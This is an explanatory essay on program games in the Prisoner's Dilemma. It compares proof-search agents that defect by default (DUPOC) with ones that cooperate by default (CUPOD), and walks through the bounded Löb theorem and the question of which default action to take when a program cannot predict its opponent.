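# What a Conditional Cooperator Should Do When It Cannot Predict Its Opponent in a Program Game

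## How a program can fail to learn what its opponent will do

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The name comes from a story about two accomplices held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both confessed. Silence stands for cooperation and confession for defection. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T (the temptation), two cooperators each get R (the reward), two defectors each get P (the punishment), and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S (the sucker's payoff). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) counts a game as a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues,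 2026) uses T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = -1. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and -1 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by 1 from defecting whatever Column does, and the same holds for Column. Two self-interested players will both defect and get 0 each, though they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player gains by changing alone.

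In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players receive the payoffs for the two actions. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011), Howard introduced program games in 1988. Tennenholtz gave the idea its standard form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He started from von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare with other files.

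A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program. Let U₁(p, q) be the first player's payoff when program p plays against program q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′ the first player could submit, and the matching inequality holds for the second player.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Suppose both players submit it. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who now submits anything else destroys the match, the other program defects, and the most the deviator can get against a defector is 0. So the pair is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation, in a game played only once. (Two programs that always defect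 are an equilibrium too. The program game adds equilibria and does not remove the bad one.)

The exact-copy program never has to predict anything, because comparing two finite texts always gives an answer. But it reacts to how the opponent's program is written and ignores what that program does. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that an irrelevant change to the code, such as an added comment, makes the program defect on what is otherwise its own copy. Two designers who implement the same idea in different programming languages get 0 each. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, raise the same worry about two communities that each write a slightly different version.

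A conditional cooperator would be a sturdier design. It cooperates if it concludes that its opponent will cooperate, regardless of how the opponent's program is written, and otherwise defects or falls back on a default. This requires predicting the opponent's move, which the program may fail to do.

### Proof search and simulation

A program can try to predict its opponent by searching for a formal proof of what the opponent will do. "This program returns cooperation when it receives my source code" is a statement about a computation, and formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can express such statements. A formal proof is a string of characters that a mechanical procedure can check. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a brute-force search that goes through all strings of up to k characters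 in alphabetical order and checks each one, where k is the program's budget. The search returns True if it finds a valid proof and False otherwise.

Critch and colleagues define two programs. DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent cooperates with it. CUPOD(k), for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects against it.

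The other way is simulation, in which the program runs its opponent's code, with its own source code as the input, and observes the output. Its budget limits the running time or how deeply one run may nest inside another. Simulation needs no logic and also works on programs that are hard to analyze. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about. Duclaux and colleagues consider the two methods closely related, because a completed run proves by computation what the program does.

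Either method can end without an answer. A proof may exist but be longer than k. Raising k allows longer proofs, but the alphabetical search quickly becomes hopeless because an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10²⁰ strings of ten characters. Critch and colleagues expect that heuristics can cut the search time enormously, as they do in existing proof software. But heuristics can't help if even the shortest proof is longer than k.

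Simulation fails when the opponent is slow. A program that stops the simulation after a million steps learns only that the opponent needs more than a million steps, not what action it will take. There is also no general way to know beforehand whether waiting longer would help, since Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops.

A program can also fail to predict its opponent because the opponent is trying to predict it. Suppose program A begins by running B on A's source code, while B begins by running A on B's source code. A's run of B then runs A, which runs B, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such pairs, which loop forever and never make a move, "incoherent". A time limit stops the loop, but neither program learns what the other will do. If A and B each allow the other 1,000 steps, the B inside A's simulation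 starts its own 1,000-step analysis, which cannot finish before A's limit runs out. The same happens to B, so both programs make whatever move their programmers chose for a timeout.

When two programs each search for a proof about the other, they do not loop forever, because each stops once it has tried all strings of length k. Some of these searches succeed even though they are circular, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. For large k, two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate, and two copies of CUPOD(k) defect.

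### A failed search is not a disproof

When DUPOC's search returns False, it is tempting to conclude that the opponent is going to defect. All that follows is that no proof of cooperation fits into k characters. Duclaux and colleagues warn against confusing three claims here. Write φ for the sentence "the opponent cooperates with this program". The claims are:

- φ has no proof of at most k characters;
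- the negation of φ has a proof of at most k characters;
- the proof system can prove that φ has no proof of at most k characters.

If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences, then a proof that the opponent defects guarantees that the search for a proof of φ fails. So does a proof that the search fails. But a failed search does not guarantee that either of these proofs exists. The search can fail even when φ is true, because every proof of φ is too long.

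A failure certificate is a proof that a given search finds nothing. If a search for a proof of a fixed sentence in at most k characters fails, a certificate always exists, because there are only finitely many strings to rule out. But the certificate may be longer than k characters, in which case another program with the same budget will not find it. This matters when one program's action depends on the failure of another program's search.

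A designer could try to close the gap by having the program search first for a proof that the opponent cooperates and then for a proof that it defects. In a sound proof system the two searches never both succeed, but both may fail, and the program still has to move. Critch and colleagues observe that an agent that thinks for a while and reaches no conclusion still takes some action, even if that action is only to delay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a program cannot delay, because its only moves are to cooperate and to defect.

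A program can fail to predict even a simple opponent if its proof budget is too small. Critch and colleagues give an example in which CUPOD(10) plays DefectBot, a one-instruction program that defects whatever its input. CUPOD(10) looks for a proof of at most ten characters that DefectBot defects against CUPOD(10). Anyone who reads DefectBot's code can see that this statement is true. But the statement takes more than twenty characters to write in their notation, and in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues specify, a proof is never shorter than the sentence it proves. The search therefore returns False, CUPOD(10) cooperates, and the payoffs are -1 for CUPOD(10) and 3 for DefectBot.

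With a budget of a billion characters, CUPOD can prove that DefectBot always defects. Critch and colleagues reckon that a hardworking undergraduate could write out the proof in full, and in any reasonable proof language it will take far less than a billion characters, which would fill about 200,000 pages. CUPOD(10⁹) therefore finds the proof and defects, and each side gets 0. DefectBot's code is the same in both matches, so the larger budget alone raises CUPOD's payoff from -1 to 0.

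DUPOC, which Critch had earlier studied under the name FairBot, makes the opposite mistake. Critch notes that against a program that always cooperates, DUPOC cooperates if its proof budget k is large enough for the shortest proof that the opponent will cooperate, and defects if k is too small. When it defects, DUPOC gets 3 and the cooperator gets -1.

### How the formal models avoid the question

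The theory of program games mostly assumes these cases away instead of prescribing a move for them. Tennenholtz writes his programs in a language without loops, so every program halts. For richer languages, he requires a program to reach an action regardless of what the other programs are, and he gives players who submit faulty programs a very low payoff and everyone else a very high one.

Cooper and colleagues allow programs that might run forever, but they leave the payoffs undefined when the submitted programs fail to halt against each other. To check whether a program is a best response, they compare it only with alternatives that halt. For simulation-based programs in general, they add restrictions to prevent what they call "strategically not halting". Without some such rule, a player who expects a bad result could presumably submit a program that runs forever, and the match would have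 no result.

Duclaux and colleagues require the set of admissible programs to be mutually halting, by which they mean that every program in the set terminates and outputs an action when given any program in the set as input.

These conventions are sensible for proving theorems about equilibria, which need a payoff for every match, but they do not help the designer of a conditional cooperator much. A program that is certain to halt must contain an instruction for when its analysis is inconclusive, and the conventions do not specify what that instruction should be. DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) both belong to the mutually halting set that Duclaux and colleagues study, but when their analysis is inconclusive, DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.

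### Three defaults and two mistakes

A program's default action is what it plays when its analysis of the opponent ends without an answer. It can defect (as DUPOC does), cooperate (as CUPOD does), or randomize. The best-known program that randomizes is the ε-grounded FairBot from Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. Its random step is not strictly a default action, because it comes before the analysis starts. The step keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, because one of the nested copies eventually cooperates without running another simulation.

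Any default will sometimes be wrong. One of the two possible errors is mistaken cooperation, which means cooperating by default with a program that defects, as CUPOD(10) does with DefectBot. A program is called unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. DUPOC is unexploitable as long as its proof system is sound, because it cooperates only when it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates.

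A program commits mistaken defection when it defects by default against an opponent that cooperates, or that would have cooperated if the default had been different. DUPOC with a small budget does this against the unconditional cooperator. The second case arises because the opponent can read the program's code, including its default. For example, suppose program A simulates its opponent for at most 1,000 steps, copies the result if there is one, and otherwise plays its default. Program B does the same with a limit of 10,000 steps. When they play each other, A reaches its limit while B is still simulating, so A plays its default. B has enough steps to simulate this and copy A's move. Both programs therefore defect and get 0 each if A's default is to defect, and both cooperate and get 2 each if it is to cooperate.

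## The case for defecting by default

A program that defects whenever its analysis is inconclusive never cooperates with a defector by default, but it may defect against a program that would have cooperated. The main argument for this default is a theorem that two copies of such a program, given a large enough budget, each find evidence that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate. Self-play might otherwise seem the worst case, because each copy needs that evidence before it will cooperate.

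### Why no opponent can exploit DUPOC

DUPOC(k) receives the opponent's source code and runs as follows.

```
DUPOC(k), given the source code of an opponent:
    go through all strings of at most k characters
    if one of them is a valid proof that the opponent,
            given the source code of DUPOC(k), cooperates:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

The program mentions its own source code. It can do this by quining, a standard technique in which a program reconstructs its own text while it runs.

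No opponent can exploit DUPOC(k) if the proof system is sound. The program cooperates only after finding a valid proof that the opponent cooperates, and in a sound system such a proof means that the opponent does. Critch and colleagues give this argument without assuming anything about the size of k or how the opponent works.

DUPOC therefore never gets less than 0, and its opponent never gets more than 2. If two copies of DUPOC cooperate, neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so Duclaux and colleagues count the pair as a program equilibrium.

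The proof rests entirely on soundness. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies the same program, under the name FairBot, with no limit on the length of its proofs. The paper notes that two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, and one of its examples is a FairBot that uses Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe this axiom is false, which would make the system unsound and let an opponent exploit this FairBot. For example, an opponent could cooperate if Peano Arithmetic contains a contradiction and defect otherwise. The unsound FairBot can prove that this opponent cooperates, so it cooperates too. The opponent in fact defects, so FairBot gets -1 and the opponent gets 3. Duclaux and colleagues avoid the problem by using one specific proof system,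 an extension of Peano Arithmetic with symbols for the two actions, and proving that it is sound.

### Why two copies seem bound to defect

When DUPOC(k) plays a copy of itself, it cooperates only if it first finds a proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k), so it must prove that it will cooperate before it can do so.

Most people conclude that the search fails. It seems that proving the other copy cooperates requires proving that it finds a proof that this copy cooperates. That in turn requires proving that this copy finds a proof that the other one cooperates, and so on. A proof with infinitely many layers does not fit into k characters, however large k is, so both searches would end without a proof and both copies would defect. Critch describes the apparent problem as the lack of a "leap of faith", since neither program contains an instruction to go first.

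Two other arguments lead to the same answer. The first is that both outcomes look consistent. If the copies cooperate, that could be because there is a proof that they do, and if they defect, that could be because there is no such proof. Nothing favors one outcome over the other, so the search presumably finds no proof and the copies defect by default. The second argument is that the problem looks hard. One might try to solve the game for smaller budgets first, the way one solves a repeated game from its last round, but the smaller cases don't help because DUPOC(k) bases its move on what DUPOC(k) does, not on what DUPOC(k - 1) does. If the question is that hard, a short proof of the answer seems unlikely, and again the copies defect by default.

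Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect, most often because of the infinite regress. Critch had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first, as did Critch himself. Some answered "cooperate", but by an invalid argument, such as that the programs would cooperate because it would be better. These polls were informal, but they leave little doubt that people expect the program to defect, although for large k it does not.

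### The bounded Löb theorem

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that whenever a proof system proves "if φ has a proof in this system, then φ is true" for a sentence φ, it also proves φ.

This is surprising because the conditional looks harmless. Critch's example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If Peano Arithmetic could prove the claim "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is false. A sound system can therefore prove such a conditional only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

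The conditional "If there is a short enough proof that DUPOC cooperates with its copy, then DUPOC cooperates with its copy" follows from DUPOC's code, without any need to trust the proof system, because the program searches for exactly that proof and cooperates when it finds one. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving, from a conditional like this and Löb's theorem, that two FairBots cooperate. But their FairBot can search forever, so no computer can run it. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length in 2016, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

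Some notation is needed to state the theorem. Let Prov(n, φ) mean "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let ⊢ φ mean "the proof system proves φ". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of lg k, the base-2 logarithm of k. Critch writes this condition as f(k) ≻ O(lg k). The parametric bounded Löb theorem is then:

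> If there is a k₁ such that ⊢ for all k > k₁: Prov(f(k), p(k)) → p(k),
> then there is a k₂ such that ⊢ for all k > k₂: p(k).

In words, suppose the system can prove that, for every large k, a proof of p(k) with at most f(k) characters would make p(k) true. Then the system can prove p(k) outright for every large k. The condition on f is there because it takes about lg k binary digits to write down the number k, and a proof about one particular k has to contain that number. If f(k) grew no faster than lg k, there might be no room left for the rest of the proof. (Critch and colleagues, when they restate the condition, require f(k) to exceed only some multiple of lg k. Critch's proof uses the stronger requirement, and the case that matters here, f(k) = k, meets both.)

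To apply the theorem to self-play, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)", f(k) = k, and k₁ = 0. The theorem's premise, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters, follows from the code. The theorem then implies that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold k₂, so the outcome is (C, C) and each side gets 2.

### How the proof gets around the regress

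Critch and colleagues summarize the proof in four steps. The version below adds the lengths for the case f(k) = k. Like theirs, it assumes that the system can verify any proof of n characters with a second proof of at most e × n characters, where e is a constant.

**Step 1.** Using Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences, we construct a sentence Ψ: "If this sentence has a proof of at most √k characters, then DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy." The bound √k is one convenient choice, since it grows faster than lg k and much more slowly than k.

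**Step 2** is to show that a short proof of Ψ would lead to a proof of cooperation. Suppose Ψ has a proof of at most √k characters. The system can then prove the "if" part of Ψ by verifying that proof, which takes e × √k characters. Proving Ψ itself takes another √k characters, and the two results together imply cooperation. The total is (e + 1) × √k characters, plus a small amount for writing down k. If e is 100 and k is 10¹², this comes to about 10⁸ characters, far below the budget. The argument so far does not depend on how DUPOC chooses its move.

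**Step 3.** If cooperation has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k)'s code finds it and cooperates. Together with step 2, this means that if Ψ has a proof of at most √k characters, then DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy. This conditional statement is Ψ itself, so steps 1 to 3 prove Ψ.

**Step 4.** This proof of Ψ is a single argument of fixed length N that covers all large k. Applying it to one particular k takes about 2N + lg k characters plus a constant, which is less than √k once k is large. So Ψ has a proof of at most √k characters. The "if" part of Ψ is therefore true, and DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy.

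The proof needs only the rule that each copy follows when it finds a proof, and it never simulates one copy analyzing the other. The self-reference in Ψ replaces the infinite stack of "the other copy proves that this copy proves" with one sentence. The argument also works for two different FairBots, as Barasz and colleagues show. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". A proof of A makes B true, and a proof of B makes A true. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make "A and B" true, and Löb's theorem then implies that both are true.

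Critch and colleagues assume that the work of verifying a proof is at most a fixed multiple of its length. Duclaux and colleagues drop this assumption. They prove a weaker bound for their own proof system, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. They verified the whole argument in Lean 4, a program that checks formal proofs, and about 96,000 of their roughly 159,000 lines of code prove that bound.

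None of this gives a usable value of k, because the theorem shows that a threshold exists without computing it. With the degree-16 bound, the argument works only if (lg k)¹⁶ is smaller than k, which, ignoring constants, requires k above about 10³². The true threshold may be much lower. Critch and colleagues list tracking exact proof lengths as an open problem.

### When DUPOC uses its default

In self-play with a proof budget k above the threshold, both copies find a proof and neither defects by default, so the default doesn't lower their payoffs.

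With a small budget, DUPOC falls back on its default of defecting. DUPOC(10) cannot find a proof that its copy cooperates, because the statement alone is too long for its budget. Both copies defect and get 0. Both would have got 2 if their default had been to cooperate, so both defections are mistaken. For budgets just below the threshold, the theorem does not establish whether the copies cooperate.

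Löb's theorem leads FairBot to cooperate with itself, even though mutual defection looked just as consistent. Barasz and colleagues attribute this to FairBot acting on a proof of cooperation. In self-play, the theorem produces whichever action the program takes when its proof search succeeds, so CUPOD, which defects when it finds a proof of defection, defects against itself. A program with one proof search and two possible moves must cooperate when the search succeeds if it defects when the search fails. Defecting by default looks unfriendly, but it lets the self-fulfilling proof be a proof of cooperation.

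Critch and colleagues extend this to human institutions. They imagine two institutions that will each cooperate once they know the other will. Each inspects the other's rules, culture and staff, and then both sign a statement that they are going to cooperate. The statement has no enforcement clause, but it is true because both institutions can read it and act on what they read. They suggest that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should first adopt policies like DUPOC's, since policies like CUPOD's could lead to self-fulfilling defection. This is an analogy, not a theorem. It would be more convincing if there were a proof of Löb's theorem that worked as directly as the signed statement, by referring to itself as a whole. They conjecture that such a proof exists.

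### Which other programs DUPOC cooperates with

Self-play would be a weak achievement if it were the only match that ended well, since the exact-copy program manages that too. Critch's broader result concerns a property he calls G-fairness. Let A be a program with budget k, let ℓ be the length of its opponent's source code, and let G be an increasing function that is never negative. A is G-fair if the proof system can prove this conditional:

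> If there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters that the opponent cooperates with A, then A cooperates with the opponent.

Critch proves that for any two G-fair programs there is a threshold r such that they cooperate with each other whenever both budgets exceed r, even if the programs have different code, authors and budgets.

The allowance G(ℓ) is needed because the two programs can have different budgets. A program limited to 1,000 characters cannot even write down an opponent's budget if that number has 2,000 digits, let alone prove anything about it, so the limit has to grow with the length of the opponent's code. Critch's sufficient condition is G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f again grows faster than every multiple of lg k. If f(k) = (lg k)², the bound is 6ℓ², and a 1,000-character opponent requires an allowance of more than 6 million characters. Plain DUPOC(k) has no allowance, so strictly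 speaking the theorem covers a DUPOC with one added.

G-fairness concerns only what a program does when a proof of cooperation exists. A program that first searches for such a proof and finds none could toss a coin, or it could search for a proof of defection and cooperate if that search also fails. Either way, it is still G-fair, and Critch's theorem still applies to it. The theorem therefore supports cooperating on proof but gives no reason to prefer one default over another. Defecting by default also makes the program unexploitable.

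An opponent also has to be analyzable to get DUPOC's cooperation. Critch and colleagues write that DUPOC rewards "legible" cooperation, meaning cooperation it can verify within its budget, and also rewards other programs that reward legible cooperation. It doesn't reward what they call "spaghetti code", which is too tangled to analyze. If a program with such code cooperates anyway, DUPOC still defects, so the program gets -1 and DUPOC gets 3.

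Critch and colleagues consider this an attractive property of DUPOC, since it gives designers a reason to write programs that others can check. But the defection in this match is still a mistake. The two programs get 2 points in total, when mutual cooperation would have given them 4, and the opponent loses 3 points because it is hard to read, not because of anything it did. Whether the incentive is worth that loss depends on whether designers can respond to it. A designer who can rewrite the program will presumably do so, but one who can't will keep losing points.

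Barasz and colleagues instead criticize FairBot for cooperating with a program that always cooperates, which gets it a payoff of 2 when it could safely have defected and gotten 3. Their PrudentBot adds a second check to avoid this.

### CIMCIC, which proves a conditional

DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also define CIMCIC(k), for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent". It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that "if CIMCIC(k) cooperates with the opponent, then the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC(k)", and it defects otherwise. This conditional is easier to prove, because any proof that the opponent cooperates becomes a proof of the conditional with a few more lines.

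CIMCIC is unexploitable as well. It cooperates only if it has proved that the opponent cooperates if it does. Since what it has proved is true, the opponent cooperates whenever CIMCIC does.

By the bounded Löb theorem, two copies of CIMCIC(k) cooperate with each other when k is large. Let p(k) be "both copies of CIMCIC(k) cooperate", and suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters. Adding a fixed number c of characters turns that proof into a proof of the conditional CIMCIC looks for. If k is greater than 2c, the longer proof fits into k characters, so both copies find it and cooperate. A proof of p(k) that short would therefore make p(k) true, which is the condition the theorem requires, with f(k) = k/2. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other.

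However, the conditional is weaker than it seems. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove the conditional. CIMCIC would then cooperate and make the proof wrong, which cannot happen in a sound system. So CIMCIC just looks for a proof of one sentence, as DUPOC does, and defects if it finds none. It does not work out what its opponent would do under each of its own two moves.

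### Why not defect once the proof is found?

Once DUPOC has proved that its opponent will cooperate, it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. Critch considers this objection by imagining two copies of the program on computers in separate rooms, printing their moves at the same moment. Neither machine's output affects the other's, so printing "defect" looks like a gain with no downside.

He replies that the gain is not available, because the opponent has read the code and searched for a proof about what it does. A program that defects after finding its proof is a different program from DUPOC, and a DUPOC opponent could never prove that it cooperates, because it doesn't. So no program can get the payoff of 3 against DUPOC, even by defecting at the last moment. The player's decision is which program to submit, and the player has already made it by the time the program runs.

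### The cost of searching for proofs

A more practical objection is that DUPOC as written could never finish, because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with their length. Oesterheld has argued for simulation partly on the ground that it takes less computation than searching for proofs.

Critch and colleagues reply that the designer can choose the order of the search. The proof of the bounded Löb theorem does not depend on the order in which the program tries the strings. If both copies of DUPOC first try the proof of their own mutual cooperation, both stop in a tiny fraction of a second and cooperate, however large k is. On this view, k only limits the length of a proof, and the running time depends on how many strings the program tries before it reaches the right one.

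The reply works for self-play, but a stored proof is about particular programs, and its details change with how each side writes its code. If DUPOC relied on stored proofs alone, it would be close to a program with a list of approved opponents, which Barasz and colleagues reject because people must then work out in advance whom to trust. Critch and colleagues accept a trade-off between speed and tolerance for different implementations.

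The other limit is that a good search order helps only if there is a proof to find. Against a program that always defects, DUPOC(k) must check every string of up to k characters before it gives up, whatever the order. A designer could shorten these matches by having the program stop as soon as it finds a proof that the opponent defects, which leaves its move unchanged. But if there is no proof within the budget that the opponent cooperates or that it defects, the program still has to check every string.

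The case for DUPOC rests on theorems about what it would do, because no one appears to have reported a run on a real computer in which it found its proof and halted with mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues included whether this can be done among ten open problems in 2022, and conjectured that an ordinary retail computer would be enough, given heuristic search in an existing proof assistant. Duclaux and colleagues made progress on four of the ten in 2026, but not on this one. They call the search finite but "computationally impractical" and prove how the programs behave without running them. Barasz and colleagues published software that computes the outcomes of matches between programs like FairBot, but it works out what programs with unlimited time would do and does not carry out their proof searches.

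### Opponents that nobody can analyze

Faster search does not help if there is no short proof of what the opponent will do. This may be the case for large neural networks, and Duclaux and colleagues name the gap between their small programs and such networks as a main obstacle to applying the theory. They hope that research on how neural networks work internally will identify features that other programs can reason about. Until then, DUPOC would defect against practically every opponent that chooses its move by running a large network, including those that would have cooperated.

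Critch and colleagues think the programs doing the predicting don't have to use formal logic. Their theorems require a reasoner that can represent numbers and computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations along with the resources they use. A learned system might do all of this. But allowing other kinds of predictors doesn't make an opaque opponent easier to predict.

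The definition of G-fairness suggests a partial way out for the designer of an opaque program. The designer can have the program first run a short, readable rule, which searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise lets the network decide. A proof that this program cooperates with DUPOC can rely on the rule alone, because the network never runs if the search succeeds. If the search allows proofs of the required length, the program is G-fair and Critch's theorem applies to it. This works only if the network cannot overrule the rule. Otherwise, the opponent again has to prove something about the network.

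## The case for cooperating by default

A program that cooperates when its analysis is inconclusive gives its opponent "the benefit of the doubt", as Critch and colleagues say of CUPOD. The appeal is clearest with opponents that cooperate but are too complicated or opaque to analyze, which do worst against DUPOC. DUPOC defects against them, so it gets 3 and they get -1. When they play a program that cooperates by default, both sides get 2.

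Some defectors will exploit a program that cooperates when it cannot predict its opponent. Less obviously, two copies of the program may defect against each other. They defect if they analyze their opponents by proof search with a large budget, and cooperate if they use simulation.

### CUPOD never defects on a cooperator

CUPOD(k) is DUPOC(k) with the two actions swapped, so it defects only after finding a valid proof that its opponent defects. If the proof system is sound, the opponent does defect, so CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, whatever the opponent's code or the budget. A program that cooperates with CUPOD therefore always gets a payoff of 2, and CUPOD never gets 3.

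In self-play with large budgets, DUPOC reaches mutual cooperation more easily than CUPOD. According to Critch and colleagues, many readers concluded the opposite. CUPOD seems nicer because it protects its opponent from exploitation, while DUPOC protects only itself.

### Two copies with large budgets defect

When two copies of CUPOD(k) meet, both search for a proof of the same sentence, "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". If a proof of at most k characters exists, both find it and defect, which makes the sentence true. As with DUPOC, the bounded Löb theorem then implies that both copies defect and get 0 for every k above some threshold.

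Both copies defect even without any sign of hostility. The infinite-regress argument that the search will fail and both copies will cooperate is as wrong here as it was for DUPOC.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that two copies of CUPOD(k) defect at exactly those budgets where two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate, so no budget lets both designs cooperate with themselves. Nothing in the programs or the proof system refers to payoffs, so "cooperate" and "defect" are just two symbols, and swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions in both programs in a match therefore swaps the outcome at every budget, and this swap turns CUPOD(k) into DUPOC(k).

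CUPOD does cooperate with its copy when its budget is too small to prove anything. Two copies of CUPOD(10), for example, cooperate and get 2 each. But CUPOD(10) also cooperates with every other program, so it plays exactly like a program that always cooperates.

A larger budget has mixed effects against other opponents. Duclaux and colleagues worked out how a large-budget CUPOD fares against a library of programs, including DBot and OBot. DBot runs its opponent against a program that always defects, then does the opposite of what the opponent did. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate both with a program that always cooperates and with one that always defects.

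| Opponent | Payoff to CUPOD(10) | Payoff to CUPOD with a large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | -1 | 0 |
| DBot | -1 | 2 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 |
| Copy of itself | 2 | 0 |

More analysis helps CUPOD against the unconditional defector. It also gets DBot to cooperate, because DBot cooperates with programs that defect against defectors. OBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with defectors, so it stops cooperating once CUPOD can identify a defector. In self-play, the loss comes only from the circular proof.

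A designer might want a budget large enough for CUPOD to prove that a one-line defector defects, but too small for it to prove that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. CUPOD would then defect against simple defectors and still cooperate with itself. Such budgets probably exist, since a proof about a one-line program is short, while the Löb argument has to include facts about proof checking. But the theorem doesn't give the value of its threshold, so a designer could not tell whether a given budget was safely below it.

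Two CUPODs cooperate with each other if one of them has a tiny budget. CUPOD(10) always cooperates, and a CUPOD with a budget of a trillion never defects on a cooperator, so they get 2 each. A program that always cooperates also gets 2 against a large-budget CUPOD, while a second large-budget CUPOD gets 0. Two large-budget CUPODs are therefore not a program equilibrium, because either player could gain 2 points by submitting a program that cooperates without analyzing anything.

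### Institutions about to become transparent

Critch and colleagues advise institutions to adopt policies like DUPOC's before they become transparent, because CUPOD defects against its copy. Two institutions may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict what it will do, though both would defect if they could confidently predict defection. They resemble two CUPODs with small budgets. If they open their records to each other, each can analyze the other much better, and a prediction that both will defect may be self-fulfilling.

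Suppose two neighboring states each keep their troops in barracks unless certain that the other will mobilize. While their plans are secret, neither is ever certain, so the troops stay where they are. If both publish their plans, a general on either side can argue that both armies will mobilize, that both staffs can follow this argument, and that both will act on it. The argument is circular, but if both staffs accepted it, both armies would mobilize under those plans and it would be correct.

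The change of policy has to come from both sides, since a DUPOC defects on a CUPOD, which cooperates with it.

The inference from programs to institutions is loose. CUPOD defects because it checks every string up to its limit and so always finds the circular proof. An institution doesn't search this way, so if nobody there thinks of the argument or believes it, cooperation may well survive disclosure.

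It would also be hard to confirm the effect from history. Critch and colleagues point to economists who see currency crises as self-fulfilling, where investors sell because they expect others to sell. But they also quote Paul Krugman's caution that such crises are very hard to distinguish from those that reasonable worries had already made inevitable. Similarly, when institutions fall out after opening their books, the books may have revealed a real intention to defect.

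### DIMCID, a failed refinement

CUPOD defects if it can prove that its opponent defects. A more discriminating program might defect only if cooperating would get it exploited. Critch and colleagues define such a program, DIMCID(k), for "Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection from the opponent". It defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that "if DIMCID(k) cooperates with the opponent, then the opponent defects against DIMCID(k)", and cooperates otherwise.

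They leave DIMCID's results against two simple opponents as an exercise, labeled easy. They answer in a footnote that DIMCID and an unconditional cooperator both cooperate, and that DIMCID and an unconditional defector both defect. Duclaux and colleagues show that the first answer is wrong for large k, although it looks safe because an opponent that always cooperates will not defect just because DIMCID cooperates.

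Let p be "DIMCID(k) defects against this opponent" and q be "this opponent defects against DIMCID(k)". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q". Any proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with one more step. So if p has a proof short enough to leave room for that step, DIMCID finds a proof of "p or q" and defects, which makes p true. Löb's theorem then implies that p is true for every large enough k. This holds for any opponent because the argument doesn't depend on q.

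With a large enough budget, DIMCID therefore defects against every program, although how large the budget must be can depend on the opponent. Against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 3 and the cooperator gets -1. Its proof is still valid, because "if DIMCID cooperates, then the opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID defects. Critch and colleagues prove two theorems about DIMCID: it defects against its copy, and it and CUPOD defect against each other. The error does not affect either theorem.

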